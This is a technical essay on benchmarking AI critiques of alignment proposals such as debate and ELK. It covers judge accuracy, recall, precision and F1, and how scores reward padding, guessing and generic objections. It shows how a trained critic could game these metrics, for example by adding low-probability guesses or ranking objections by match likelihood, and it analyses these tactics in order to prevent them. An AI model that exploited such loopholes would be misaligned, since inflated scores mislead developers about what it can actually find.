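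Giving half credit to an objection that identifies the right step but doesn't explain the weakness would separate a model that finds the weak spot from one that finds nothing. It would also allow more than the six possible scores that all-or-nothing scoring gives for five equally weighted entries. But debate has only a handful of steps, so a critique could collect half the available credit by saying that each might fail, without explaining any weakness. Finer grades are also harder to apply. The model judge that Kim and colleagues used agreed with human labels on 92.7% of pairs when judging only whether two criticisms were the same, and on 83.5% when sorting them into four categories.

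The main score should count only full matches, and a secondary score can also include partial matches. If training raises the secondary score but not the main one, the model has learned to find the flawed part of a proposal but not to identify what is wrong with it.

### From critique to credits

Scoring starts by splitting the critique into objections. Kim and colleagues relied on the marks that human reviewers leave, such as bullet points, words like "first" and "second", and paragraph breaks. These help, but one bullet point can contain two claims, and three paragraphs can argue for the same one. A useful test is whether a reader could accept one part and reject the other. Examples and evidence stay with the claim they support. The person or model doing the splitting shouldn't have seen the reference list, because they may split the critique to match its entries.

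Next, the scorer merges restatements. A critique may make the same point in its introduction, body and conclusion. If two passages describe the same failing step and the same mechanism, they make one objection, and the judge should work from the fullest version. The repetition doesn't earn a second credit or count as an unlisted objection.

The judge then compares every objection with every entry, so eight objections and six entries require 48 comparisons. For each comparison, the judge records the level reached and quotes the words that support it. The judge continues even after finding a good match, because the same objection may fit another entry better.

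In the last step, each objection can earn credit for at most one entry, and each entry can be credited only once. Suppose a list has one entry on obfuscated arguments and another on claims that are each correct but mislead when taken together. A critique's first objection is that a debater can win with a long argument in which every step the debate's judge checks is true, and the judge scoring the critique decides that this fits either entry. Its second objection is that a debater can hide a false step where neither side will find it, which fits only the entry on obfuscated arguments. If the first objection is matched to that entry, the second earns nothing and the critique gets one credit. Matching the first objection to the other entry gives two credits. The scorer should use the pairing with the highest total, so that the result doesn't depend on the order in which the critique raises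 its points.

Shared vocabulary can't establish a match, because a critic who wrote "obfuscated arguments are no threat, since the honest debater can always find the false step" would deny the entry using nearly all of its words. Software that compares texts by overall similarity has a related problem. Kim and colleagues tried two embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers and measure how close the lists are. The models agreed with the human labels on 77.4% and 80.5% of pairs, even though the researchers had tuned the similarity cut-off on the same pairs. Six language models that read both criticisms together with the paper agreed with the labels on 89% to 93%.

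### Accidental, vague and double matches

Sometimes a critique states the right point and then gives an example that shows a misunderstanding. When Cooper and colleagues rated philosophical critiques, models occasionally seemed to make a correct point by accident, and the raters disagreed about how much credit it deserved. A critique of debate might read: "A debater can hide a false step where neither side can find it. For example, he might cite a study that his opponent hasn't read." But the opponent could read the study and find the mistake, so the example describes an ordinary error that takes some effort to expose.

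The judge should use the example to decide what the first sentence meant, and here that reduces the credit to half. Otherwise a model could earn full credit for a memorised sentence it can't apply. A clumsy example shouldn't lower the credit if the critic still understands the mechanism, as when a critic illustrates obfuscation with RSA-2048 but gets the number of digits wrong.

Vague remarks cause the opposite problem, because an expert may read into them an understanding the critic hasn't shown. "Complex arguments can be hard to evaluate" will remind an expert of obfuscated arguments, while a newcomer might take it as a remark about tired judges. Cooper and colleagues found it easier to read a simple, obvious point into a loosely written critique than a sophisticated one. They suggest choosing texts that require critics to spell out more. One of their scoring methods ignores most of a critique's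 ratings if the human rater gave it less than 0.5 out of 1 for clarity, because a rater who doesn't understand a critique can't reliably judge its strength.

The scoring rules can require the judge to quote the words in the objection that state the mechanism of the weakness, and to refuse full credit if there are none. In doubtful cases, a second reader who knows the proposal but not the list can read the objection and explain what fails and why. If that explanation leaves out the mechanism, the first judge probably supplied it from the list. This check matters most for famous weaknesses, which experts will recognise from even a slight hint.

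An objection can also cover two entries. For example, "A debater can hide a false step in a long argument or change the meaning of a word halfway through" describes two mechanisms, so the scorer should have split it. Cooper and colleagues rate how closely each critique keeps to a single issue, and a similar rating could flag objections that need further splitting.

An objection is harder to score when it gives a single idea that explains two listed weaknesses. For example, an ELK strategy might penalise the reporter both for relying on late results and for looking at too many parts of the predictor. A critic might object that either penalty will favour imitating the viewer whenever the viewer's belief is easier to read off than the truth. This explains both of ARC's counterexamples, and the critic has arguably understood more than someone who lists them separately. The objection earns full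 credit if the list groups the two counterexamples under a shared heading and counts them once, but only one credit out of two if they are unrelated entries. It is better to regroup the list than to let one general objection collect several credits, because that rule would also reward objections as general as "the judge might be fooled".

### Matching against known errors

Researchers have tried strict matching in fields where experts can usually agree on what went wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains long written solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, a constructed language. Some solutions are correct, and others contain errors that experts have described or located.

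In medicine, two clinicians separately assessed GPT-4's answers to exam questions without seeing the official answers, and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each. The researchers excluded 97 of the 319 questions because neither clinician had reached the official answer. In science, 20 specialists, most with doctorates, checked and often rewrote false solutions so that each had a subtle but definite first error, and recorded the step where it occurred. For law, surgery and Lojban, two or three specialists reviewed every sentence of arguments that models had written. They agreed on 80% to 84% of the sentences, and the researchers excluded those that only one specialist had faulted.

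The models under test had to say whether a solution was correct or flawed and describe any error they found. A Claude model then judged each description against an expert's. Its instructions were to count a match only if both explicitly mentioned the same errors, to make no assumptions, and to give no partial credit. When several experts had described an error, the judge used only one of their descriptions.

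One programming problem shows why the rule has to be strict. The program was supposed to print the heights of the three tallest mountains, but it skipped any height equal to the one before. GPT-4 noticed the check for duplicates, called it unnecessary and concluded that the program worked. Two human programmers pointed out that if two of the top three mountains are equally tall, the program prints fewer than three heights. GPT-4 had found the right line of code and used much the same words as the programmers, but it missed the error.

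Models that were similarly good at detecting flawed solutions could differ widely in how often they identified the flaw. On the science problems, GPT-4o classified 70% of solutions correctly and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 75%, but GPT-4o found the error the expert had identified in only 41% of the flawed solutions, compared with 65% for Claude. This matters for critiques of alignment proposals because their verdicts carry little information. Almost any critic of debate will conclude that it might fail, so the value of a critique lies almost entirely in the reason it gives.

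Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) added newer models for the version that appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. The table gives the share of errors for which the best model's description matched the expert's, next to a comparison figure.

| Material | Best model | Comparison | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 80% | 34% | One clinician |
| Science | 69% | 79% | A model shown the correct solution too |
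| Mathematics | 87% | 91% | A model shown the correct solution too |
| Programming, arguments with a wrong verdict | 77% | 60% | A second programmer |
| Programming, arguments with a right verdict but faulty reasons | 40% | 26% | A second programmer |
| Law | 82% | 59% | One lawyer |
| Surgery | 82% | 85% | Majority of three clinicians |
| Lojban | 87% | 87% | One Lojban expert |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The comparison figures are more useful here because they show that even a competent critic would not score 100% under this rule. In science and mathematics, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the correct solution alongside the flawed one and asked it to describe the first error. It still failed to match the experts on about a fifth of the science problems. Some of the low human figures have other causes. The clinicians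 often disagreed about the medical answer itself, and in most of the programming arguments with a correct verdict, only one of the two programmers had noticed a flaw.

Objections to alignment proposals should be harder to match to listed weaknesses than the errors in *FindTheFlaws* are. Most of the solutions in that dataset are divided into numbered steps or sentences, so an error has a location, while an objection to a proposal such as debate may concern an assumption that the paper never states. Recchia and colleagues also warn that their judge may favour certain ways of describing an error. Anyone who builds a reference list can check for this by asking several experts to restate each entry in their own words and counting how many restatements the judge accepts. If the judge rejects a quarter of them, it will reject at least that share of a model's objections that state the same weaknesses.

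### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge's *sensitivity* (Se) is the share of real matches it accepts, and its *specificity* (Sp) is the share of non-matches it rejects. Kim and colleagues measured both for a model judge on 164 human-labeled pairs of criticisms. The judge accepted 61 of the 70 pairs that made the same criticism (Se = 0.871) and rejected 91 of the 94 that didn't (Sp = 0.968).

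The observed match rate mixes the real matches that the judge accepted with the false ones:

observed rate = Se × true rate + (1 − Sp) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives what statisticians call the Rogan-Gladen correction:

corrected rate = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With these error rates, an observed match rate of 30% implies a true rate of about 32%, but an observed 5% implies a true rate of only about 2%. At an observed 5%, most of the matches are false. In 1,000 comparisons with about 22 real matches, the judge would accept 19 of those and wrongly accept 31 of the other 978. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of about 20%. The judge finds too many matches below that rate and too few above it.

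When a critique is compared with a reference list, real matches will usually make up less than 20% of the comparisons, because most objections have nothing to do with most entries. If a critique with eight objections recovers all six entries on a list, only 6 of the 48 comparisons are matches, or 12.5%. If it recovers two, the judge will accept, on average, 1.7 real matches and 1.5 false ones.

At low rates the correction also depends heavily on how well the scorer knows the judge's specificity. Kim and colleagues estimated it from three false matches in 94 pairs. With only one false match, an observed 5% would be corrected to 4.6%, and with six the result would be negative. Kim and colleagues sensibly set negative results to zero, but such a result mainly shows that the judge is too inaccurate to measure so low a rate. The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes equally often on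 all kinds of pairs. Kim and colleagues had to assume this for pairs of human criticisms, because their labelled set contained no such pairs.

If the judge favours one model's writing style, the judge's sensitivity differs between models, and applying the same correction to all of them won't remove the bias. The formula also doesn't identify which matches are wrong, so it can correct an average over many critiques but shouldn't be used to adjust the score of a single one.

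Correcting the share of matching pairs is also not enough to correct the share of entries that a critique recovers. The judge can wrongly match any of a critique's objections to an entry that the critique missed. If the judge's mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one false match for that entry would be about 23% with eight objections and 54% with 24. The real figures may be lower, since a judge is less likely to confuse an objection with an entry on an unrelated topic, but longer critiques will still gain more from the judge's errors. It would therefore be better to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on whole critiques. Experts would mark which entries each critique recovers, and the scorer would compare the judge's decisions with theirs, separately for short and long critiques.

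## Counting matches without rewarding padding

Comparing a critique with the reference list shows how many objections earned credit, how many didn't, and which entries went unmatched. The formula that turns these results into a score determines whether a critic does better by writing more. Longer critiques already gain a little from the judge's mistakes, and under some formulas they gain much more from guessing. *Padding* is anything a critic adds to raise the chance of a match without adding valid criticism.

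### Recall, precision and F1

The table lists five weaknesses in debate, with made-up weights. In this hypothetical example, a panel has graded each weakness for severity from 1 to 3, and five experts have separately listed the flaws they see in the proposal.

| Weakness | Severity | Experts who named it |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated arguments | 3 | 5 |
| Debaters who avoid precise answers | 1 | 4 |
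| True claims that mislead together | 2 | 2 |
| Words whose meaning shifts | 1 | 3 |
| Unwanted disclosure in the transcript | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 15 |

Suppose a critique raises six objections and two of them earn credit, one for evasive debaters and one for shifting words. *Weighted recall* is the share of the list's total weight that the critique recovers. With the severity weights, that is:

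weighted recall = (1 + 1) / 10 = 20%

If every entry counts the same, this becomes ordinary recall:

recall = 2 / 5 = 40%

*Precision* is the share of the critique's objections that earn credit:

precision = 2 / 6 = 33%

*F1* is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which stays close to the lower of the two. A critic who raises a single objection and gets it right has 100% precision and 20% recall. The ordinary average would be a flattering 60%, but F1 is 33%. With equal weights, F1 can be written directly in terms of the counts, where TP ("true positives") is the number of credited objections, n the number of objections and L the number of entries:

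F1 = 2TP / (n + L) = (2 × 2) / (6 + 5) = 36%

Under this scoring rule, a critique gets credit only for objections that match weaknesses on the experts' list. Also crediting valid objections that aren't on the list would raise the precision of some critiques, but it wouldn't change how many listed weaknesses they identify.

### Severity or popularity

Weights could come from either column of the table. Weighting each weakness by the number of experts who named it adapts the Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in 2004 for evaluating summaries. They collected several human-written summaries of the same text, split them into units of content, and weighted each unit by the number of summaries that contained it. A few units appear in every summary and many appear in only one, which gives the pyramid its shape.

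Weighting each weakness by how many experts mentioned it is attractive for alignment proposals because experts struggle to estimate severity, but mentions are easy to count. If five contest judges listed a plan's weaknesses in advance, their lists would supply the counts.

However, a point's popularity is better evidence of its importance in a summary than in a list of flaws. A summary has to be short, so its writer leaves out whatever seems less important. An expert who lists weaknesses has no such limit and may include a minor flaw just because it is obvious. Whoever compiles the list can set a similar limit by asking each expert for only the three weaknesses they would most want fixed.

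Even then, the number of experts who mention a weakness can be a misleading guide to its importance. Experts on debate have read the same posts, so five mentions of obfuscated arguments may all go back to Barnes and Christiano. A weakness mentioned only once may be trivial, or only one person may have noticed it so far. Many experts might leave out unwanted disclosure, however serious it is, because it entered the literature so recently.

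Two critiques that each find two of the five weaknesses have the same recall, 40%, if all weaknesses are weighted equally. Suppose one finds the evasive debaters and the shifting words, while the other finds the misleading combinations and the unwanted disclosure. The first scores 20% with severity weights and 47% with popularity weights, and the second scores 50% and 20%. A benchmark should include both the severity-weighted and popularity-weighted scores, and if they rank the models differently, the results should report that difference instead of only one ranking.

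Severity grades can be as coarse as "major" and "minor". In *ScholarEval*, Moussa, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) collected 1,076 points that reviewers had made about 117 research ideas in AI, neuroscience, biochemistry and ecology. A language model extracted the points, which include strengths as well as weaknesses, and labelled each as major or minor. Six subject experts then checked the results. In one neuroscience study, the lack of a neutral baseline condition was a major weakness, and an unclear rule for selecting data points from the brain scans was a minor one.

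Experts can probably agree on two or three grades more easily than on a ten-point scale, but the scorer still has to turn the grades into numbers. If a list has two major and six minor weaknesses, and a major one counts double, the minor ones make up 60% of the total weight. If a major one counts five times as much, they make up 37.5%. Experts are unlikely to have a firm view on whether the ratio should be two or five, so the scorer should choose it before seeing any results and check whether another choice would change the ranking.

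### When a guess pays

Recall never penalises an extra objection, because the list's total weight is fixed and another objection either recovers an entry or leaves the score unchanged. A critic scored on recall therefore has an incentive to keep adding objections after running out of good ones, and twenty objections will usually score higher than six.

Coverage in *ScholarEval* is the same as recall, so a system can raise its score by making more points. Moussa and colleagues built a system that searches the scientific literature before it evaluates a research idea. It covered over 20% more of the reviewers' points, in relative terms, than OpenAI's Deep Research, a commercial tool that also searches and reasons. Coverage alone can't show how much of that gain came from better points and how much from more points. The result is more convincing because Moussa and colleagues also compared the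 two systems on depth, evidence and how easily a researcher could act on the feedback, and ran a study in which 18 experts tried both.

F1 does penalise extra objections, but how much depends on how well the critic is already doing. Suppose a critic is considering one more objection, which has probability p of recovering an entry that nothing else in the critique has matched. Adding it raises the expected number of credited objections from TP to TP + p, and the number of objections from n to n + 1. The expected score rises if:

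2(TP + p) / (n + 1 + L) > 2TP / (n + L)

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves:

p > TP / (n + L) = F1 / 2

Adding an objection raises a critic's expected F1 exactly when the objection's chance of matching an entry is more than half the critic's current F1. For example, two critics might each have raised five objections against a list of five entries. The weaker critic has one match and an F1 of 20%, so another objection helps if its chance of matching is above 10%. The stronger critic has four matches and an F1 of 80%, so the chance must be above 40%. An objection with a 25% chance would therefore raise the weaker critic's expected score to about 23% and lower the stronger critic's to about 77%.

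This means a weak critic should include guesses that a strong one should leave out. Training a weak model on F1 will therefore reward guessing until the model improves, and by then the habit may be hard to remove. Since F1 can't exceed 100%, the threshold is never above 50%, so an objection that is more likely than not to match is always worth including.

The judge's errors can push even worthless objections over the threshold. Our weak critic has four entries still to recover. If the judge had the 3% false-match rate of Kim and colleagues' judge and its errors were independent, an irrelevant objection would have about a 12% chance of matching at least one of those entries, which is above the 10% threshold. The real chance may be lower, but someone should measure the error rate on irrelevant objections before relying on F1.

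F1 is one of a family of scores that give recall and precision different importance. In the general version, recall counts β times as much as precision:

Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / (n + β²L)

An extra objection raises a critique's expected Fβ score if its chance of a match is more than Fβ / (1 + β²), where Fβ is the current score. With β = 3, which heavily favours recall, this threshold can't exceed 10%, so almost any plausible guess raises the expected score. With β = 0.5, the threshold can be as high as 80%. A developer who worries about missing a fatal flaw will want a large β, which does the least to discourage padding.

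The alternative is to add a reward v for each match and subtract a fixed penalty c for each objection that earns no credit. An extra objection gains pv − (1 − p)c on average, which is positive when:

p > c / (v + c)

With a reward of 1 for a match and a penalty of 0.5 for a miss, adding a point raises a critic's expected score only if the point has more than a one-third chance of matching. This threshold is the same for weak and strong critics. Multiple-choice exams use a similar rule when they deduct a third of a mark for each wrong answer, so that blind guessing among four options gains nothing on average. The designer of a critique benchmark has to measure how often blind guesses succeed, since that rate isn't known in advance as the 25% is on an exam.

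Under a fixed penalty, a critic that raises no objections scores zero, so a model whose objections are mostly below the threshold can learn to raise one famous weakness and stop. If v is the weight of the entry, the threshold also varies by weakness. With a penalty of 1, a guess at an entry worth 3 raises the expected score if its chance of matching is above 25%, but a guess at an entry worth 1 needs a chance above 50%. This pushes critics towards well-known serious flaws, which a developer may not mind. Totals are also hard to compare across proposals, because a guess is more likely to match an entry on a list of twelve weaknesses than on a list of four.

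### Two ways of counting precision

All of these thresholds depend on counting an objection as wrong if it fails to match. A scorer could instead check whether the objection is true. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) took this approach in an early scoring system called MetaCritique. GPT-4 split each critique into the smallest self-contained statements. Precision was the share of those statements that were factual, and recall was the share of a reference critique's statements that the critique being scored made or implied. F1 combined the two in the usual way, but the formula 2TP / (n + L) doesn't apply because precision and recall counted different things.

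The reference critique also came from GPT-4, so recall measured how much a critique had in common with GPT-4's opinion rather than an expert's. The critiques were of flawed answers to 100 questions, in tasks such as summarisation and reasoning. Each answer had one critique by a person and two by models. The table shows how four critics scored. AUTO-J and SelFee were small open models for writing critiques, and some of the researchers behind MetaCritique had also built AUTO-J.

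| Critic | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 83% | 61% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 64% | 69% |
| AUTO-J | 76% | 71% | 71% |
| SelFee | 70% | 51% | 54% |

The human critiques were the most accurate but had a lower F1 than those from GPT-3.5 or AUTO-J. They were also shorter, averaging 3.3 statements in the test set, compared with 8.1 for model critiques and 7.0 for the GPT-4 references. A short critique is unlikely to cover a reference twice its length, even if it makes the decisive point. This is a reason to use a list of separate, weighted weaknesses as the reference instead of a whole critique, which also contains minor remarks that a good critic might leave out.

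Measuring precision by counting true statements instead of matches avoids penalizing valid points that aren't in the reference. But it allows another kind of padding, because adding a statement raises precision whenever its chance of being true is higher than the critique's current precision. A critique with eight true statements out of ten has 80% precision. Adding ten safe remarks, such as "debate involves two agents" and "a human picks the winner", raises precision to 90% and can't lower recall. A scorer who uses truth for precision must therefore count only statements that claim something in the proposal fails. Even then, a critic can add true objections that would apply to any proposal.

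Sun and colleagues had postgraduates label the same statements by hand and computed a second F1 from those labels. On critiques written by models, the automatic F1 had a correlation of 0.89 with the human one, compared with 0.39 for a single overall grade from GPT-4. The comparison favours MetaCritique, because the human F1 used the same formula, the same statements and the same GPT-4 references. GPT-4 also revised the flawed answers using each of two critiques, and the critique with the higher score tended to produce the better revision, which is a better sign. Sun and colleagues don't recommend recall for creative tasks, where there are many good answers and nobody can collect every useful criticism. Nobody can collect every useful criticism of an alignment proposal either, even if several experts contribute to the list.

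The more recent *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on the reference list. It used reviews from The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science and publishes the results. On 45 papers, GPT-5 Pro's overall ratings agreed with those of the human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other, with rank correlations of 0.44 and 0.43, after an adjustment for comparing the model with an average of several people.

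The comparison also covered criticisms of 14 of the papers. GPT-5.2 Pro produced a ranked list of the main issues in each paper. The reference list came from The Unjournal's managers, who had condensed the experts' reviews and graded each issue as "Necessary", "Optional but important" or "Unsure". Coverage was the share of human issues that the model also raised, and precision was the share of the model's issues that matched a human one. Both varied widely between papers. On some papers the model found nearly every issue on the human list, and on others it missed key criticisms or raised issues that weren't on the list.

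These results are hard to interpret, partly because GPT-5.2 Pro judged the issues it had raised itself. Human checks were still under way, although Klotzbücher and colleagues report that the early ones agreed with the automatic scores. A human issue counted as covered if the judge rated its best match at least 30% close, which is much looser than requiring the same mechanism. Their online appendix, *Results*, adds a stricter measure that averages the closeness of the matches. If a paper has five human issues whose best matches are 100%, 30%, 30%, 30% and 0% close, its coverage is 80% but its average closeness is only 38%. The appendix calls this measure weighted coverage, but the weights reflect how close the matches are, not how much the issues matter.

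The precision figures are the least reliable. *Just Ask the Model* defines precision in one place as the share of the model's issues that match a human one, and in another as the share that are "genuinely substantive". An issue can easily be substantive without matching. According to the appendix, some of the unmatched issues may have appeared in an individual expert's review before the managers left them out of the summary. A critic who agreed with one reviewer about something the managers considered secondary would therefore lose precision. The popularity count of one has the same problem, except that here the objection earns no credit.

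### Caps, rankings and length allowances

The simplest remedy for padding is to cap the number of objections each critic may raise, for example at five. But a critic with only two good objections can still add three weak ones, and scoring by recall encourages this because wrong objections don't lower the score. It can also try to fit several flaws into one objection, so the scorer has to split objections before applying the cap. A strict cap hurts thorough critics most. If the experts' list has eight equally weighted weaknesses and the cap is five, the highest possible recall is 62.5%. Setting the cap to the length of the list avoids this, but it tells the critic how many weaknesses to look for.

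Another option is to let critics write as much as they like but ask them to rank their objections, and count only the first few. This is better for a thorough critic, because its eighth objection can't lower the score and developers can still read it. The ranking also helps developers, who have limited time and want to see the worst problem first. However, a model that learns how the scoring works will rank its objections by how likely they are to match, not by how serious they are. Its most original objection would then come last. The method also works less well for a human essay that builds up to its main point than for a model instructed to rank its objections.

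The original Pyramid score similarly compares a summary with the best possible one that has the same number of content units. If a critique's two objections match evasive debaters (named by four experts) and shifting words (named by three), its weight is 4 + 3 = 7. The best possible pair would have a weight of 5 + 4 = 9, so the critique scores 7/9, or 78%. A third objection that matches nothing raises the best possible weight to 12 and lowers the score to 58%. But after five objections, the best possible critique already includes the whole list, so further padding has no effect on the score. This is a serious problem for a critique with twenty objections, though it hardly matters for a summary, which has a length limit.

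None of these methods deals with text that contains no objection at all, such as long introductions and repeated points. For that, a scorer can set a length allowance. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used one from 2003 for questions such as "Who is Aaron Copland?". Assessors listed the facts that a good answer might contain, called *nuggets*, and marked each as vital or merely okay. Recall counted only the vital ones. Each nugget of either kind in an answer earned it an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. An answer within its allowance had perfect precision, and a longer one got:

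precision = allowance / length

A scorer could allow a critique 100 words for each credited objection. A 600-word critique with two credited objections would then have a precision of 200/600, or 33%, and a 200-word critique with the same two objections would have 100%. Okay nuggets would also be useful for scoring critiques. A weakness that the proposal's authors concede could add to a critique's word allowance without adding to recall, so that the critique isn't penalized for mentioning it.

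A length allowance rewards very short guesses. In the 600-word critique, a 15-word guess raises expected precision if it has more than a 5% chance of matching, whereas under ordinary precision the threshold is 33%. The rule that an objection must state the mechanism helps, because a bare phrase like "obfuscated arguments" gets no credit, but one sentence is often enough to state a mechanism. The allowance is also unfair to some valid objections that need a lot of space. Nobody could properly explain the careful robber in the ELK report in 15 words, and every word of a clarifying example counts against the critic. It would be fairer to base the allowance for each entry on the length of the experts' explanation.

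A judge can also rate separately how much of a critique is irrelevant, as Cooper and colleagues do. This catches repetition and filler that a count of objections misses, and the judge doesn't have to penalize an example that is long but useful. But a fluent critic can make filler look relevant, and an expert may consider background unnecessary even if a newcomer would need it. It is better to report this rating next to the main score than to subtract it, because subtracting makes the result depend on how many points of recall the scorer chooses to deduct for a page of filler.

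For comparing models, the best of these options seems to be asking for a ranked list and scoring only the first three to five objections. This limits the number of guesses that count without penalizing a critic for listing more. The scorer can report precision over the whole critique separately, which will show whether a model got its score with six objections or sixty.

### Judges that prefer longer answers

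Even a formula that discourages padding depends on the judge treating long and short critiques alike. Model judges tend to prefer longer answers, and researchers list this length bias among their standard faults. The bias is most likely to affect a judge that gives a whole critique a single grade, because detail and confident prose can pass for quality. Comparing one objection with one entry should help, since the judge decides only whether two short texts state the same mechanism. But a longer objection still gives the judge more text that might resemble the entry. The requirement that the judge quote the words stating the mechanism partly protects against this.

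Sun and colleagues had judges choose the better of two critiques only when models had written both, because differences in style between human and model writing could have biased their choices. A benchmark that uses human critiques as a baseline can't avoid the problem this way, and the human critiques will often be shorter.

To test whether a judge is biased by length, a scorer could vary the length of critiques while keeping their objections fixed. For example, thirty critiques of debate could each be rewritten at half and at double their length, with no objection added or lost. Recall should stay the same, and any change is due to the judge. Plotting scores against length is less informative because better critics may also have more to say.

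To test whether the score rewards padding, the scorer could add five objections to each critique, taken from critiques of an unrelated proposal. Recall should stay the same, and precision should fall. An expert has to check the borrowed objections first, because some may nearly match real weaknesses of the proposal being critiqued. For example, the difficulty of telling a good decomposition from a bad one is a criticism of amplification, but it comes close to real weaknesses of debate. If the padded critiques recover an extra 4% of the experts' list on average, a new model that writes critiques as long as the padded ones and beats the old model by 4% may not have found anything new.

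## Objections that would fit any proposal

Even without borrowing from other critiques, a critic can pad its own with objections that aren't specific to the proposal. An objection is *generic* if it would read equally well against most other proposals. For example, a model could write "This may not scale to more capable systems" about debate, amplification or the company's plan to have a small model check emails, without reading any of them. People also call a criticism generic when it is true and happens to apply widely, and a score that treats both kinds alike will penalize good critics.

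### Empty remarks and shared weaknesses

The objection "This may not scale" doesn't specify what would grow, which part would break or what would happen then, so no fact about the proposal could show that it is wrong. It should receive no credit and should count against the critique's precision.

The objection "Debate relies on a human judge who makes mistakes" is true, but it also applies to amplification and most other schemes for human oversight. A developer can't do much with it without knowing which mistakes matter or when the judge will make them.

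Pointing out the same weakness becomes useful when a critic traces it to a particular step. Suppose the question is whether a hospital's drug-dosing program is safe, and the program has a bug because one part records doses in milligrams and another reads them as micrograms. In a debate, the honest debater points out the mismatch, and his opponent replies that a third part converts the units. If the debate reaches its limit there, the judge, who can't read code, has to guess. In amplification, the person might ask one question about each part of the program and none about whether the parts use the same units. Every answer is correct, but the person wrongly concludes that the program is safe.

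Human fallibility causes both failures, but they need different fixes. Debate would have to continue until it reached a claim the judge could check. Amplification would need a rule requiring some of the smaller questions to cover the connections between parts.

A critic who explains either failure deserves full credit, even if ten other proposals fail in a similar way, because each proposal's failure is a separate finding. A critic who says only that judges make mistakes gets no credit in the main score, because that statement gives no mechanism. It shouldn't count as wrong, though, if the scorer measures precision by validity.

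Testing critiques for generic objections only works if the reference list is specific too. If an expert's entry reads "relies on human judgement", a critique that says only that matches it perfectly, and a model can get credit for the same objection on every proposal whose list has such an entry. Evaluators should therefore test the reference entries first.

### The swap test

One way to look for generic objections is to score a critique against the wrong proposal. The scorer compares a critique of debate with the list for debate, then with the lists for amplification, an ELK strategy and so on, and subtracts:

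swap score = score on its own list − average score on the other lists

A critique made entirely of objections that fit any proposal would score about the same against every proposal's list of weaknesses, so its swap score would be close to zero.

*Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024) used a similar comparison as a control. GPT-4 wrote feedback on 3,096 papers from *Nature* and related journals and on 1,709 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The researchers measured what share of its criticisms matched those of an individual human reviewer. For the control, they compared GPT-4's feedback on each paper with a human review of a different paper. They chose the other paper from the same journal and broad field, such as biological sciences, or, for ICLR, at random from the same year's submissions.

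| Papers | Overlap with a review of the same paper | Overlap with a review of another paper |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* and related journals | 30.85% | 0.43% |
| ICLR | 39.23% | 3.91% |

If GPT-4 had given every paper much the same comments, shuffling would have made little difference. The large drop shows that very little of the overlap came from comments that fit any paper. It doesn't show that most of GPT-4's comments were specific, because about 42% of its comments on the journal papers matched no human reviewer, and a vague comment that matches nobody adds nothing to the overlap before or after the shuffle. Some of the 308 researchers who tried the system on their own papers complained that the feedback was too vague to act on.

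Subtracting the swapped score also penalizes critics for finding real weaknesses that several proposals share. In a small benchmark covering debate, amplification and one ELK strategy, the list for debate might have five equally weighted entries and the list for amplification four. Suppose two critiques of debate each recover two of the five entries, so both have a recall of 40%. The first raises evasive debaters and words whose meaning shifts, which match nothing on the other lists. The second raises shifting words and this objection: "A false answer can be split into parts that all look sound, and nobody can find the bad part without checking everything." This objection matches the entry on obfuscated arguments in the list for debate, but also one of the entries for amplification.

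| Critique of debate | Debate | Amplification | ELK strategy | Swap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive debaters, shifting words | 40% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Parts that all look sound, shifting words | 40% | 25% | 0% | 27.5% |

The second critique identified the best-documented weakness of debate, but its score drops only because amplification has a version of the same problem. The size of the penalty is also arbitrary, because it depends on which other proposals are in the benchmark. If there were nine others instead of two, and none of the new ones shared the weakness, the swap score would be about 37%.

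The test barely affects empty remarks. Under a strict matching rule, "this may not scale" matches no entry on any list, so there is no credit to subtract. If the lists are good and the judge is careful, most of the credit the test subtracts will be for weaknesses that proposals share.

The swap test is more useful for checking the judge, much like adding borrowed objections to test for padding. If critiques of debate appear to recover 10% of the weaknesses in an unrelated proposal, the judge is accepting matches too easily. This is closer to how Liang and colleagues used the test, since they shuffled the reviews to check the overall overlap and didn't deduct anything from individual reviews.

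### Discounting objections that recur

Another approach gives less weight to an objection the more often a model uses it. Search engines do something similar with words: "the" appears in every document and says nothing about what any of them is about, while "amplification" appears in few and says a lot. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AAAR-1.0*, a benchmark of research tasks for AI, applied this idea to the weaknesses that models list in scientific papers. Their measure is called ITF-IDF:

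ITF-IDF = (1/w) Σⱼ [ (1/mⱼ) Σᵢ log(mⱼ / Oᵢⱼ) × log(w / Rᵢⱼ) ]

Here w is the number of papers and mⱼ is the number of weaknesses the model lists for paper j. An embedding model measures how similar two weaknesses are. For each weakness i on paper j's list, O is roughly the number of times the review makes the same point, calculated by adding up the similarities between that weakness and every weakness on the list, including itself. R is roughly the number of papers that receive the same criticism, calculated by adding up the similarities between that weakness and the closest match on each paper's list. If a model makes the same criticism of every paper, R equals w, the second logarithm is zero, and the criticism adds nothing to the score.

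Lou and colleagues used 993 submissions to ICLR 2023, drawn evenly from the conference's 13 subject tracks and split about equally between accepted and rejected papers. The papers were long, so the models read them in pieces of 2,000 or 3,000 words, and the researchers merged the results.

| Reviewer | ITF-IDF |
|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 7.69 |
| GPT-4o | 5.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.91 |
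| An AI reviewing system built on GPT-4o | 2.23 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.98 |

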